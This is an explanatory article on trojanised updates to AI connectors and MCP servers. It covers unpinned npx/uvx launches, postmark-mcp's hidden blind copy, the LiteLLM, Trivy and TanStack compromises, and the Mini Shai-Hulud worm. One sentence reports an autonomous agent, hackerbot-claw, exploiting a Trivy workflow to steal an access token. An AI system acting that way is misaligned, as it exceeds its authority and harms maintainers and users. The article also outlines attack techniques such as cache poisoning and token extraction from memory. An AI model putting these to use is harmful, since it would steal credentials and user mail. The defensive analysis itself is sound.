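# Trojanised updates to trusted AI connectors: lockfiles, update review, SLSA provenance and Sigstore

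## What a connector is and how its updates reach the user

A connector is software that lets an AI assistant or agent use an outside service, a tool or another model. Common connectors open files, query databases, read calendars and post to team chats. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in late 2024 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's developer introduction, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, calls the same software an "MCP server" when a developer builds it and a "connector" when a user adds it to Claude. Despite its name, an MCP server often runs on the user's own computer.

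Connectors change often, and new releases usually reach the user without the user making a new decision. A trojanised update exploits this by hiding malicious code in a new release of a package that people already trust. The main defences are lockfiles, waiting periods, review, build provenance and signing, which act at different points between the programmer's source code and the program on the user's machine.

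*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in the official MCP Registry in August 2026, eleven months after the registry's earliest entry. The registry is a directory that lists connectors and points to where their code is held. Of the version records, 73.1% point to an ordinary software package and 35.9% point to a connector that runs on someone else's machine (some records do both).

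### What a mail connector can reach

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email meeting minutes to a colleague. The model picks a tool that the mail connector offers and fills in the recipient, subject and text. The AI application passes this request to the connector, which uses the key for the user's mail account to call the mail provider, then confirms that the message was sent. The connector handles the full text of every message as well as the key, which the model never needs to see. One line of code added to the connector could send a copy of each message to a stranger without changing the confirmation.

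Connectors can also reach much more than mail. The official Model Context Protocol guide to local servers warns about its own example, a connector for files: "The server runs with your user account permissions". A program with those permissions can usually read the user's documents and the files in which cloud providers' command-line tools keep their credentials. Some connectors are also given keys directly. In one of the guide's sample configurations, the key for a web search service is in the same block as the command that starts the connector. The application passes the key to the connector as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. A connector to other AI models may hold a paid key for each provider.

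Some applications ask the user for approval before a tool runs. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 Model Context Protocol (MCP) applications on GitHub and found a blocking approval step in only 37.2%. Even where this step exists, it restrains the model much more than the connector. Malicious code inside the connector's own process can read a file without any tool call, and a user who approves an email sees the recipient the model chose but not one the connector adds afterwards. MCP's *Security Best Practices* recommends, but does not require, that applications run local servers in a sandbox that restricts their access to files and the network.

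### From source code to running process

A release of the mail connector starts in a source repository, a shared store of the code and its history. A maintainer, someone with the right to change the package or publish its releases, accepts a set of changes and marks the result as, say, version 1.4.2. This typically starts the build pipeline, a series of automated jobs that often run on rented machines. The pipeline copies the source, downloads the tools and packages the build needs, translates the code into the form that will run, and packs it into an artifact, the file that users download. Build tools may merge hundreds of source files into one and strip out names and comments, so the artifact can look very different from the source, and a person who reads the repository is not reading the code that will run.

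The pipeline then publishes the artifact to a registry, a public service from which people download packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A package consists of code, a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs. The registry must check that whoever uploads a package is authorised to do so. For years, uploaders usually proved this with a password or a long-lived publishing token, which a thief could copy and use from anywhere. A newer form of proof is an OpenID Connect (OIDC) token, which the build platform issues to a single job and which expires within minutes. The token contains the names of the job's repository and workflow, which the registry compares with those the maintainers registered in advance.

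Installers and users can check that a downloaded artifact is the right file if they already have its correct hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing even one byte gives a different result. A digital signature ties the file to a signer, who computes it with a private key, and others verify it with the matching public key. Both checks succeed even if the file already contained malicious code when the publisher hashed and signed it.

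On the user's machine, an installer looks up the package by name in the registry, picks a version, downloads the artifact and unpacks it. It does the same for every package the connector needs, and for every package those need in turn. The packages the connector itself lists are its direct dependencies, and those installed only because another package needs them are transitive dependencies. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, resolved the dependencies of 50 popular npm projects and found an average of 30.9 direct and 52.8 transitive ones. For 50 PyPI projects, the averages were 4.2 and 6.1. Projects varied widely, and the npm count includes tools that only a project's own developers install, so an ordinary user would receive fewer packages. The publisher of any one of these packages can put code on the user's machine, and the user has probably never heard of most of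 them.

Last, the AI application starts the connector. In the words of the Model Context Protocol specification, "the client launches the MCP server as a subprocess". The client is the part of the AI application that communicates with the connector, and a subprocess is a program that another program starts. The client and the connector exchange messages over the connector's standard input and output.

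### How a new release arrives unseen

In the official Model Context Protocol guide, the user edits a configuration file to "automatically start the Filesystem Server whenever you launch the application". The example entry contains a command (npx), an option (-y), the package name and the folders the connector may open, but no version number.

The npx command runs a package without a separate installation step. If the package is missing, npx normally prompts the user before downloading it, but the -y option approves the download without a prompt. According to npm's documentation, npx also downloads the package without prompting when it has no terminal, which is usually the case when an AI application starts a program in the background.

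The version a user receives depends on details that few users know. Microsoft's *Your agent just scaffolded a project from 2020* (2026) explains that npx, when given no version number, selects the newest release that fits the installed version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In Microsoft's test, an AI agent requested a project template and received one from July 2020, twelve versions behind the current one, yet the command reported success.

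Starting a connector does not always download a new copy. npm keeps packages in a cache and may reuse them. Its Python counterpart, uvx, takes the newest version on its first run. According to *Tools*, part of the documentation from uvx's maker, Astral, it then uses the cached copy until the user clears or refreshes the cache or requests another version. A command that names no version therefore updates at irregular times, such as on a new laptop, after the cache is cleared, or on a build machine that starts empty each time. With "@latest" after the package name, uvx looks for the newest release every time it runs. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes running the latest version as common practice among users of MCP servers. A connector can also start without the user's involvement, since the protocol's specification recommends that applications restart a connector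 that exits unexpectedly.

Naming an exact version in the command closes this route for the connector itself, but often not for its dependencies. Connectors commonly list dependencies as version ranges, such as "at least 23 but below 24", and the installer may take the newest release in the range. A trojanised release of a small library can therefore reach the user even if the connector's own version has not changed in months.

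Some connectors come as container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The publisher can move an image's tag, such as "latest", to different contents at any time, and the next machine that fetches the tag receives the new contents under the old name. Companies that pin exact versions often rely on an update bot, which watches the registries and proposes each new version as a change to the project's files. The bot makes the update visible, but a team that lets it merge changes automatically once the tests pass is again leaving the decision to the publisher. Users don't see the installer at all with one-click desktop extensions, which Anthropic offers so that users need not edit configuration files, or with hosted connectors, whose vendors change the code on their own machines.

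Connectors are updated often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents cope with changing connectors, traced the publication history of 515 MCP servers on npm and collected 9,273 versions, or about 18 per server. Kraishan found that 41% of the servers in the MCP Registry had published more than one version. Among those servers, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network addresses, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. The Registry does not record the definitions of a server's tools, so it does not show when what a tool does has changed.

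An update can also take effect without a new request for consent. *Security Best Practices* requires applications with one-click setup to display the exact command before connecting a new local server. But an unversioned command is identical before and after a trojanised update, so checking it again would not reveal the change. Automated audits are also harder because the names of the files that list servers vary. JavaScript projects declare their dependencies in a file with a fixed name, so scanners can find it easily. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of MCP applications keep their list of servers in a file, but the most common name, mcp.json, accounted for only 30.7% of these.

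### When the code in a package runs

Package code can run at four moments, and the moment determines who is exposed and which tests can catch it.

An npm package can include install scripts, which are commands that run during installation. An attacker can use them to run code even if nobody starts the connector. For most of npm's history, these scripts ran automatically, even for transitive dependencies. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced an end to this default, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the release of npm 12 with install scripts off unless the user allows them. The change does not protect people who stay on older versions. Python packages distributed as source code can also run build code during installation.

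Code can also run at import, when a program loads the package. In a connector, this happens practically every time it starts, and the code can be in the libraries it loads as well as in its own files. Turning off install scripts does not prevent this.

In Python, attackers can use a less familiar method, the ".pth" file. Whenever the Python interpreter starts, it reads any such files in its package folder and executes each line that begins with an import command. If a package installs one, every Python program that uses the same folder will run the package's code, including programs unrelated to the connector. uvx limits the damage by giving each tool an isolated environment.

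The last possibility is code that acts only when someone uses the tool. In the mail example, the hidden copy goes out only when the assistant sends a message. A scanner that installs the package in a sandbox, loads it and monitors it for suspicious behaviour will miss this code, because loading the package doesn't trigger it. To find it, someone has to read the changed lines or run a test that sends a real message and examines what leaves the machine.

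### Trojanised updates and lookalike packages

A lookalike package imitates the name of a well-known one so that people install it by mistake. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives the example of "slack-mcp-server" on PyPI, an unofficial package whose name seems official. Users can prevent this mistake by carefully checking the name and publisher before installing. A trojanised update, by contrast, reaches users who chose correctly. The package has the right name and its earlier releases did what they promised, so the user's original check was sound when they made it. An attacker can combine the two methods. The publisher of postmark-mcp impersonated the mail company Postmark and built trust over 15 versions before adding code that secretly copied users' mail.

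### Where code can be swapped

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP has no built-in way for an application to check that a connector is still the one the user approved. The checks have to come from outside the protocol, and each covers only part of the chain. Comparing hashes detects a file that someone has replaced in the registry, but misses a malicious release if the recorded hash is that of the malicious file. Checking where a build took place detects an upload from an attacker's laptop, but misses malicious code that a maintainer put into the source. Neither check covers code that the connector fetches after it starts. *MCP-38* lists this practice among its examples because it changes a server's behaviour without updating the main package.

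| Point in the chain | How an attacker swaps the code | What still looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | A maintainer, or someone using a maintainer's account, adds malicious code | The artifact matches the source and comes from the usual pipeline |
| Dependencies | The publisher of a package further down the tree releases a malicious version | The connector's own code and version number |
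| Build pipeline | Tampered build steps or tools alter the artifact, or misuse the job's right to publish | The source code and the identity of the pipeline |
| Publishing account | A thief uploads an artifact from another machine | The source code, the package name and the account |
| Registry or container tag | Someone with control of the service replaces a file, or moves a tag to another image | The name by which users fetch the connector |
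| Installer and launch settings | An altered configuration or cache leads to a different package, or back to an old version with known flaws | The copy in the registry |
| Running process | The connector downloads further code after its start | The installed artifact and its hash |

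## Malicious releases published from a maintainer's account

A registry accepts a new release from anyone with valid credentials to publish the package. In September 2025, the publisher of a mail connector released a version that copied his users' emails. In March 2026, a criminal group stole credentials to publish LiteLLM, a library that many AI tools depend on. Stronger logins and more careful handling of credentials can prevent such thefts, but they can't stop a legitimate publisher from releasing malicious code.

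### The publisher who added a line to postmark-mcp

The npm package postmark-mcp let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, found that the publisher had copied the code from a connector in Postmark's public GitHub repository. Postmark had not published that connector on npm, so an imitator could take the name.

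Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line that blind-copied outgoing mail to the publisher's address. Recipients cannot see who was blind-copied, and the connector's confirmation to the assistant still listed only the intended recipient and the subject. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compared version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and found only one other notable change, a line that sets the reply address.

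In version 1.0.18 of the connector, whose code Snyk published in full, the tool for ordinary messages adds a blind copy, but the tool that sends messages from a template does not. Koi's statement that the connector copied every email is therefore slightly too broad.

Koi reported that the package had 1,500 downloads a week and roughly estimated how many emails were copied to the publisher. It assumed that a fifth of the downloads were in active use, representing about 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copies daily. Only the download figure was measured, and it is a poor guide to the number of users because one user can download a package many times and automated services also fetch new packages.

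Accounts differ on how long the publisher spent building trust. Koi said the tool had become part of developers' daily work and warned that such a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. The registry dates show a much shorter history. According to Snyk, version 1.0.0 appeared on npm on 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 on 17 September. ReversingLabs' package database page, *postmark-mcp*, listed version 1.0.9 as 14 days old in a copy from 29 September, which also points to 15 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September.

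The publisher therefore released all fifteen harmless versions in about two days. By 25 September the package was gone from npm, so the malicious versions were available for about eight days at most, and Koi's weekly download figure can cover little more than one week. A user who thought the version number showed a long track record could have checked the package's first release date. Two days of harmless releases fit a plan from the start at least as well as they fit Koi's speculation that an honest developer had run into money trouble or accepted a bribe.

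Koi asked the publisher for an explanation. He did not reply, but he deleted the package. This prevented new installations, but existing ones kept copying mail until their users removed them. Snyk counted 31 other packages under the same npm account and advised users to consider removing those too.

No check on the publisher's identity would have prevented this malicious release, because he used his own account and a digital signature on version 1.0.16 would have been genuine. Koi caught the change with a monitoring product it sells, which flagged the difference in behaviour between versions.

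### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's publishing credentials

LiteLLM, an open-source project maintained by BerriAI, lets a program use models from many providers through a single interface. According to PyPI's operators, it is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. Machines that run LiteLLM hold keys for those providers, which makes it a valuable target. However, Trend Micro found that the attackers reached LiteLLM through the tools its developers used, as part of a wider campaign that did not specifically target AI infrastructure.

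The attack began in another project, Trivy, which is Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their build pipelines. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository in late February 2026 and took an access token with wide rights. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so an intruder who still had access may have seen some of the new ones.

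Someone with enough rights can move a tag in a source repository to different code, as with container images. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the access that had survived to move 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build jobs, to malicious code. Four minutes later it published a malicious release of the Trivy scanner itself, version 0.69.4.

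LiteLLM's pipeline also used Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, BerriAI's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to an exact version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read publishing credentials that a scanner does not need. In *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets that the scanning job could access.

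Boost Security also found a gap in this explanation. In every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March, the job's logs showed the clean Trivy version 0.69.3, and LiteLLM did not use trivy-action. Boost Security concluded that if the malicious scanner was the cause, it had probably arrived as a direct download from GitHub or as a container image, perhaps on a developer's own machine. A sample of runs cannot rule out the company's explanation, but the exact point of theft remains unconfirmed.

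CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, wrote that the poisoned build had produced and published the malicious releases, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported that the attacker had uploaded them directly to PyPI, bypassing the official pipeline. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the difference, CloudSEK replied that the accounts covered different stages of one attack, since its own evidence was about the theft of the credential and LiteLLM's was about how the credential was then used.

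The evidence for a direct upload is strong. LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main branch of its repository, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) noted that the repository had no tag or release for version 1.82.8. The advisory from the Python Packaging Authority, a group that maintains Python's packaging tools, also describes the theft of a publishing token followed by an upload.

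### Two versions with different triggers

TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In 1.82.7 the malicious code was in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server, a program that passes requests to model providers on behalf of other programs. The code ran only when something loaded that file, so developers who used other parts of LiteLLM could have it on disk without running it.

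Version 1.82.8 kept this code and added a ".pth" file, which ran the malware whenever any Python program started in the same environment. A team could be exposed without knowing it had LiteLLM installed, because agent frameworks and connectors often install it as a transitive dependency.

The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, and environment variables, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models. It encrypted this data and sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. If it found credentials for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, it tried to install itself on every machine in the cluster. According to SOCRadar, if the transfer failed, the malware created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data there.

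A mistake in the new trigger exposed the attack. The ".pth" file started a second Python process to do the stealing. That process also read the file and started another, and this repeated until the machine ran out of resources.

This happened on a machine at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools. A connector running in Cursor, an AI code editor, had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A FutureSearch engineer noticed the problem and traced it using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the company reported the release to PyPI. If the malware had started only one process, the user would have had little reason to investigate.

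TeamPCP then tried to suppress the warning. Boost Security found that the attackers also controlled chief executive Krrish Dholakia's GitHub account. They used it to close the public report about the malware 61 minutes after a researcher opened it. Of the 334 comments on that report, 293 were generic, such as thanks for a helpful tip, which made the real discussion hard to find. The attackers therefore partly controlled the project page where users looked for advice during the attack. They also used the account to make 70 of BerriAI's private repositories public in just over three minutes.

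### How long the malicious releases were available

LiteLLM stated that the releases were available for about 40 minutes, and many later accounts repeat this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) instead gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocks further downloads.

PyPI runs the registry and can see its records, and two other facts support its figure of 2 hours 32 minutes over LiteLLM's 40 minutes. The public report on GitHub opened at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload, when the releases would already have been in quarantine by LiteLLM's account. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, well above the roughly 1,700 a minute that PyPI estimates for all LiteLLM installations in normal times. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, it is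 about 780 a minute.

PyPI used the same comparison to estimate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify an exact version and installed the newest one, so TeamPCP could reach them without persuading anyone to update. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build pinned exact versions, but the project had not pinned the version of the scanner in its own pipeline.

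PyPI traced malicious releases of a second package, telnyx, to the same exposure of credentials through Trivy. Developers use the package to access Telnyx's phone and messaging services. The releases were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. Warnings from PyPI's trusted reporters, which carry extra weight, triggered an automatic quarantine. For both packages, more than an hour passed before PyPI received its first report, and this delay is the main argument for waiting a few days before installing a new release.

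### What the estimates of harm measure

In August 2026 two companies described the data that TeamPCP had taken. CloudSEK published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations, and Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) analysed an archive of 153 gigabytes. SOCRadar then examined the individual records for 2,188 organisations. The figures differ partly because the companies counted different things.

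| Figure | Counted by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 119,000 | PyPI | Downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases, not separate users |
| 433,909 | Hudson Rock | Files in the stolen archive |
| 118,829 | Hudson Rock | Captures from build machines that it could link to a company |
| 2,488 | Hudson Rock | Corporate domains linked to those captures |
| 2,188 | SOCRadar | Organisations with a record of when their data first and last appeared |
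| 2,085 | SOCRadar | Organisations among those 2,188 whose data first appeared before 24 March |

News reports often gave the number of files, rounded to 434,000, as the number of build pipelines. CloudSEK used the same wording in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, but told The Hacker News that the figure was a count of captured files and transfers of stolen data. One pipeline can run many times and leave a file each time.

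The larger problem is that the totals mostly measure the theft through Trivy, not through LiteLLM. Hudson Rock presented the archive as the result of the LiteLLM releases, and GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) attributed all 2,488 organisations to "one 40-minute window". SOCRadar's dates rule this out. The earliest record is from 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release, and 95% of the organisations were in the data before anyone could have downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions. Only 103 first appeared on 24 March, though some of the others may have been hit again that day.

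The lists could also be too short, because Hudson Rock found many files that contain working passwords and keys but no email address, domain or server name to identify their owner. An organisation's presence on a list does not prove that anyone used its credentials. The number of secrets is also a poor guide to severity, since SOCRadar found one organisation with 3,459 secrets in just six files.

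The confirmed cases are far fewer. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. Checkmarx, a security company, said that credentials from the Trivy attack had given intruders access to its GitHub repositories. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account, from which the attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

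### Why two-factor login did not stop the uploads

Two-factor login requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a hardware key or a code from a phone. PyPI has required publishers to enable it since the beginning of 2024, so the requirement was in force when TeamPCP uploaded the malicious versions.

Two-factor authentication protects a maintainer's account at login. A thief who knows only the password cannot log in, create a publishing token or change who may publish. A hardware key also protects against fake login pages because it does not respond to the wrong site, whereas a user can be tricked into typing a code on a fake page.

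A publishing token lets a build job upload a release when nobody is present to enter a two-factor code. The registry therefore accepts the token by itself, from any machine, until someone revokes it. Two-factor authentication may have protected the creation of LiteLLM's token, but not its use. LiteLLM at first suspected that someone had broken into a maintainer's PyPI account, but with a stolen token the attackers did not need to log in.

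Long-lived tokens also let one theft lead to another. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware takes publishing tokens from developers' machines, and attackers use those tokens to put the same kind of malware into more packages. Deleting the malicious package does not invalidate a copied token. In July 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use credentials from the TeamPCP campaign long after the first attacks, and told organisations to replace any that the attackers could have reached.

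### What LiteLLM changed in spring 2026

BerriAI first replaced its credentials, paused new releases and hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company, to investigate. To check whether the attackers had tampered with earlier versions, BerriAI also downloaded twenty of them from PyPI, searched them for traces of the malware and compared their contents with the source code, which matched in all twenty cases.

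The lasting reforms addressed the three weaknesses that Dholakia and Jaff had named. The project split its pipeline into unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, each in its own isolated environment. A malicious scanner can still falsify the results of a scan, but it can no longer reach the publishing credentials. The project pinned the components in its GitHub build jobs to exact versions, so that moving a tag would no longer change the code that ran, and began to do the same on CircleCI, which ran the rest of the pipeline. It also planned a waiting period before adopting new versions of its dependencies.

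LiteLLM replaced its stored PyPI upload token with trusted publishing, which uses short-lived OIDC tokens. PyPI reported that telnyx made the same change. LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 through the new pipeline on 30 March, six days after the attack, and began signing its container images so that users could check where they came from.

These changes would have made the March attack much harder, since a scanner would have found no long-lived PyPI token to steal. They gave less protection against an attacker who controlled the repository and the pipeline. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that an attacker gained that control in October 2026 and released another malicious version. The attacker used a different key, which LiteLLM had accidentally published in May and never revoked.

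## Malicious releases built by the project's own pipeline

The March upload of LiteLLM bypassed the build pipeline, which left a mismatch between PyPI and the source repository. An attacker who takes over the pipeline leaves far fewer signs, because the malicious release comes through the official channel, from the usual build platform, with the same kinds of signature as earlier releases.

An attacker who controls the pipeline can also do more damage than one with a stolen publishing token. A token usually works for only one registry and its owner can revoke it, whereas a pipeline may publish to several places and use many credentials. LiteLLM's official container image stayed clean in March, but in October an attacker who controlled the pipeline released a malicious PyPI package and malicious container images seven minutes apart.

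If a project uses trusted publishing, an attacker who wants to publish under its name has to get one of its build jobs to publish the release. At TanStack, an outsider planted code that a release job later ran. At LiteLLM, an intruder took over accounts that could change and approve releases.

### How an outsider's code reached TanStack's release job

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack npm packages. The attacker did not steal an npm token or edit the release workflow. Tanner Linsley, the project's founder, explained the attack the same day in TanStack's *Postmortem*.

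Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project by editing a copy of the repository (a "fork") and opening a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept the edits. Many projects run automated jobs on these proposals, such as tests. GitHub gives jobs started by the ordinary trigger few rights and can hold a newcomer's job until a maintainer approves it. Another trigger, pull_request_target, runs the job in the context of the project's own repository and skips that approval. This trigger is safe for tasks such as labelling proposals, as long as the job never runs the proposed code.

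TanStack used pull_request_target for a job that measured how each pull request would change the size of its packages. The job had to build the proposed code, which meant running it. The attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build", which eventually contained a file of about 30,000 lines. TanStack's normal tests never ran on the pull request because they were waiting for a maintainer's approval, but the size job started immediately.

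The workflow's author had seen the danger and given the job read-only permissions. These stopped the job from changing the source code, but it could still write to the cache, which stores downloaded packages so that build jobs don't have to fetch them again. GitHub's caching component writes with an internal credential that the permission setting does not control. The size job shared its cache with jobs on the main branch, including the one that publishes releases.

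The attacker's code put altered files in the cache under the name that the release job would look for. The attacker could predict that name because it contained a hash of a file in the public repository. GitHub saved the 1.1-gigabyte poisoned entry at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later, the attacker changed the pull request to match the current main branch, so that it appeared to contain no edits. The attacker then closed the pull request and deleted its branch, but the poisoned entry remained in the cache.

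Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix from another contributor, which started the release job as usual. The job restored the cache and ran the attacker's code.

The release job had permission to request an OIDC token, which it needed for trusted publishing. The malicious code searched the memory of the program that runs jobs on the build machine, extracted the token and uploaded packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. Meanwhile, a second accepted fix had started another release job, which restored the same cache and produced the second set of malicious versions at 19:26.

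npm had no reason to refuse the uploads. The token was genuine and named the right repository, workflow and branch. The packages even carried valid provenance, a signed statement of which build platform made a file and from which source.

Linsley argues that the attack needed all three weaknesses. Running an outsider's code gave the attacker access only to a job that could not publish. Poisoning the cache helped only if a job with publishing rights later loaded it, and stealing the token from memory required code already running on that job's machine. None of the methods was new. According to the postmortem, the researcher Adnan Khan had described this kind of cache poisoning in 2024, and the attacker copied the memory-reading script word for word from a March 2025 attack, including the comment that credited its source.

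Linsley listed as an open question whether the size job's setup step had actually called the caching component, which still had to be checked in the logs. The timing and name of the cache entry fit his explanation well. Later accounts repeat his explanation without this reservation, but they rely on the postmortem and so add little independent support.

### Why TanStack's users heard about it quickly

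TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. The postmortem credits the discovery to Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines, and a researcher with the username carlini, who opened the public report. It puts the time to discovery at about 20 minutes, but its timeline places the public report at around 19:50, half an hour after the first upload.

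Luck helped expose the attack. The malicious code broke TanStack's tests, so the project's release jobs were failing while new versions appeared on npm. The packages had also grown noticeably. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, compared one package with an earlier clean version and found that its unpacked size had risen from under 0.9 to 3.2 megabytes. Linsley thought that an attacker who kept the tests passing could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

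Removing the packages took longer than finding them. npm does not let publishers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, and nearly all the affected packages had dependents. TanStack could mark the versions as deprecated, which warns users but does not block installation. It then had to wait for npm's security team to remove the files. By Linsley's account, this added hours during which people could still install them.

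### The spread to Mistral AI and MCP servers

The malicious versions ran their code during installation. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), they also looked up other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. An infected developer or build machine could therefore spread the malware to other projects without any action by the attacker. Security researchers call this worm Mini Shai-Hulud, and Kurmi attributed it to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM.

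The worm reached more than 170 packages, according to the SLSA project, which publishes a specification for judging build provenance. Kurmi's list includes Mistral AI's client libraries on npm and PyPI, which programs use to call the company's models. It also includes guardrails-ai, a Python package for checking what models produce, and dozens of packages from the automation company UiPath, some for building agents. Three others are MCP software, judging by their names: @squawk/mcp, cmux-agent-mcp and nextmove-mcp.

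People who judge a connector by its publisher could miss this kind of compromise. A developer could lose control of the connector's releases by installing a malicious update to a web library for another project, and there would be no sign of it in the connector's source code or its maintainers' conduct.

Deleting an infected package did not necessarily remove the malware. Kurmi found that it added itself to the settings of Claude Code and the VS Code editor, and to the operating system's background services, so that it would restart after a reboot.

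Stolen credentials also harmed companies that had only used the packages. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reported that the attack hit it on 11 May. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users. At the security company CrowdSec, intruders used a GitHub token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories through a former employee's account, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026).

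### The @7nohe and MemTensor compromises

In July, GitHub, which also runs npm, announced that it had made several changes to counter such attacks. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes them as a way to disrupt the attackers' techniques and limit the damage. GitHub Actions is the service that runs GitHub's build jobs.

The worm returned a month later. On 28 August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, a tool that generates code for connecting web applications to online services. All ten had valid provenance. 三村 (2026) reported in *TanStack Query向けnpmにサプライチェーン攻撃 10個の悪性バージョン公開、認証情報を窃取する自己増殖型ワーム* that the project's regular GitHub build jobs had released them.

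Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes three separate triggers that could start the malware during installation. It also reports that the worm could now spread to PyPI and RubyGems, Ruby's package registry, as well as within npm. An infection in a JavaScript tool could therefore spread to a Python connector.

In September, attackers compromised packages from MemTensor, which develops MemOS, an open-source memory framework that lets AI agents store and retrieve information. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reported malware in two MemTensor packages, a plugin for the AI agent OpenClaw on npm and MemoryOS on PyPI. Both placed programs on the user's machine that stole developers' secrets, with versions for different operating systems.

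A memory plugin gives an attacker regular chances to run code. An agent normally loads the plugin at startup and calls it whenever it needs something from an earlier session. Malicious code triggered by either event would run during everyday use, without an install script.

### From an exposed key to LiteLLM 1.107.0

After the March attack, LiteLLM isolated its publishing jobs and adopted trusted publishing. With enough control over the project's GitHub repositories, the October attacker could choose which code the publishing system released without breaking either measure.

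*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the events to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.

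The agent platform needed a GitHub token because it wrote code and proposed it on GitHub. The token it held came from the account of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of that owner's rights. LiteLLM could have created a separate account for the platform, with rights limited to the task.

On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token, which gave owner-level access to every LiteLLM repository. Two-factor login did not help because the token came from GitHub's command-line program, and GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed the second factor. It does not require the factor again, even for sensitive changes that would require it on the website.

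The attacker then added workflows to branches of internal repositories. These workflows collected the secrets available to LiteLLM's build jobs, including similar GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. Outside evidence supports this part of the account. In *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, Zanki (2026) found that such workflows had run in LiteLLM's repository eleven days before the malicious release. The attacker also entered other internal systems, where they mainly looked for keys to AI models.

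A separate "releaser" repository fetches LiteLLM's code, builds it and publishes the package. The attacker first proposed a change that would make the releaser fetch the code from a malicious repository. This failed because few people could approve changes there and the attacker controlled none of their accounts. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly.

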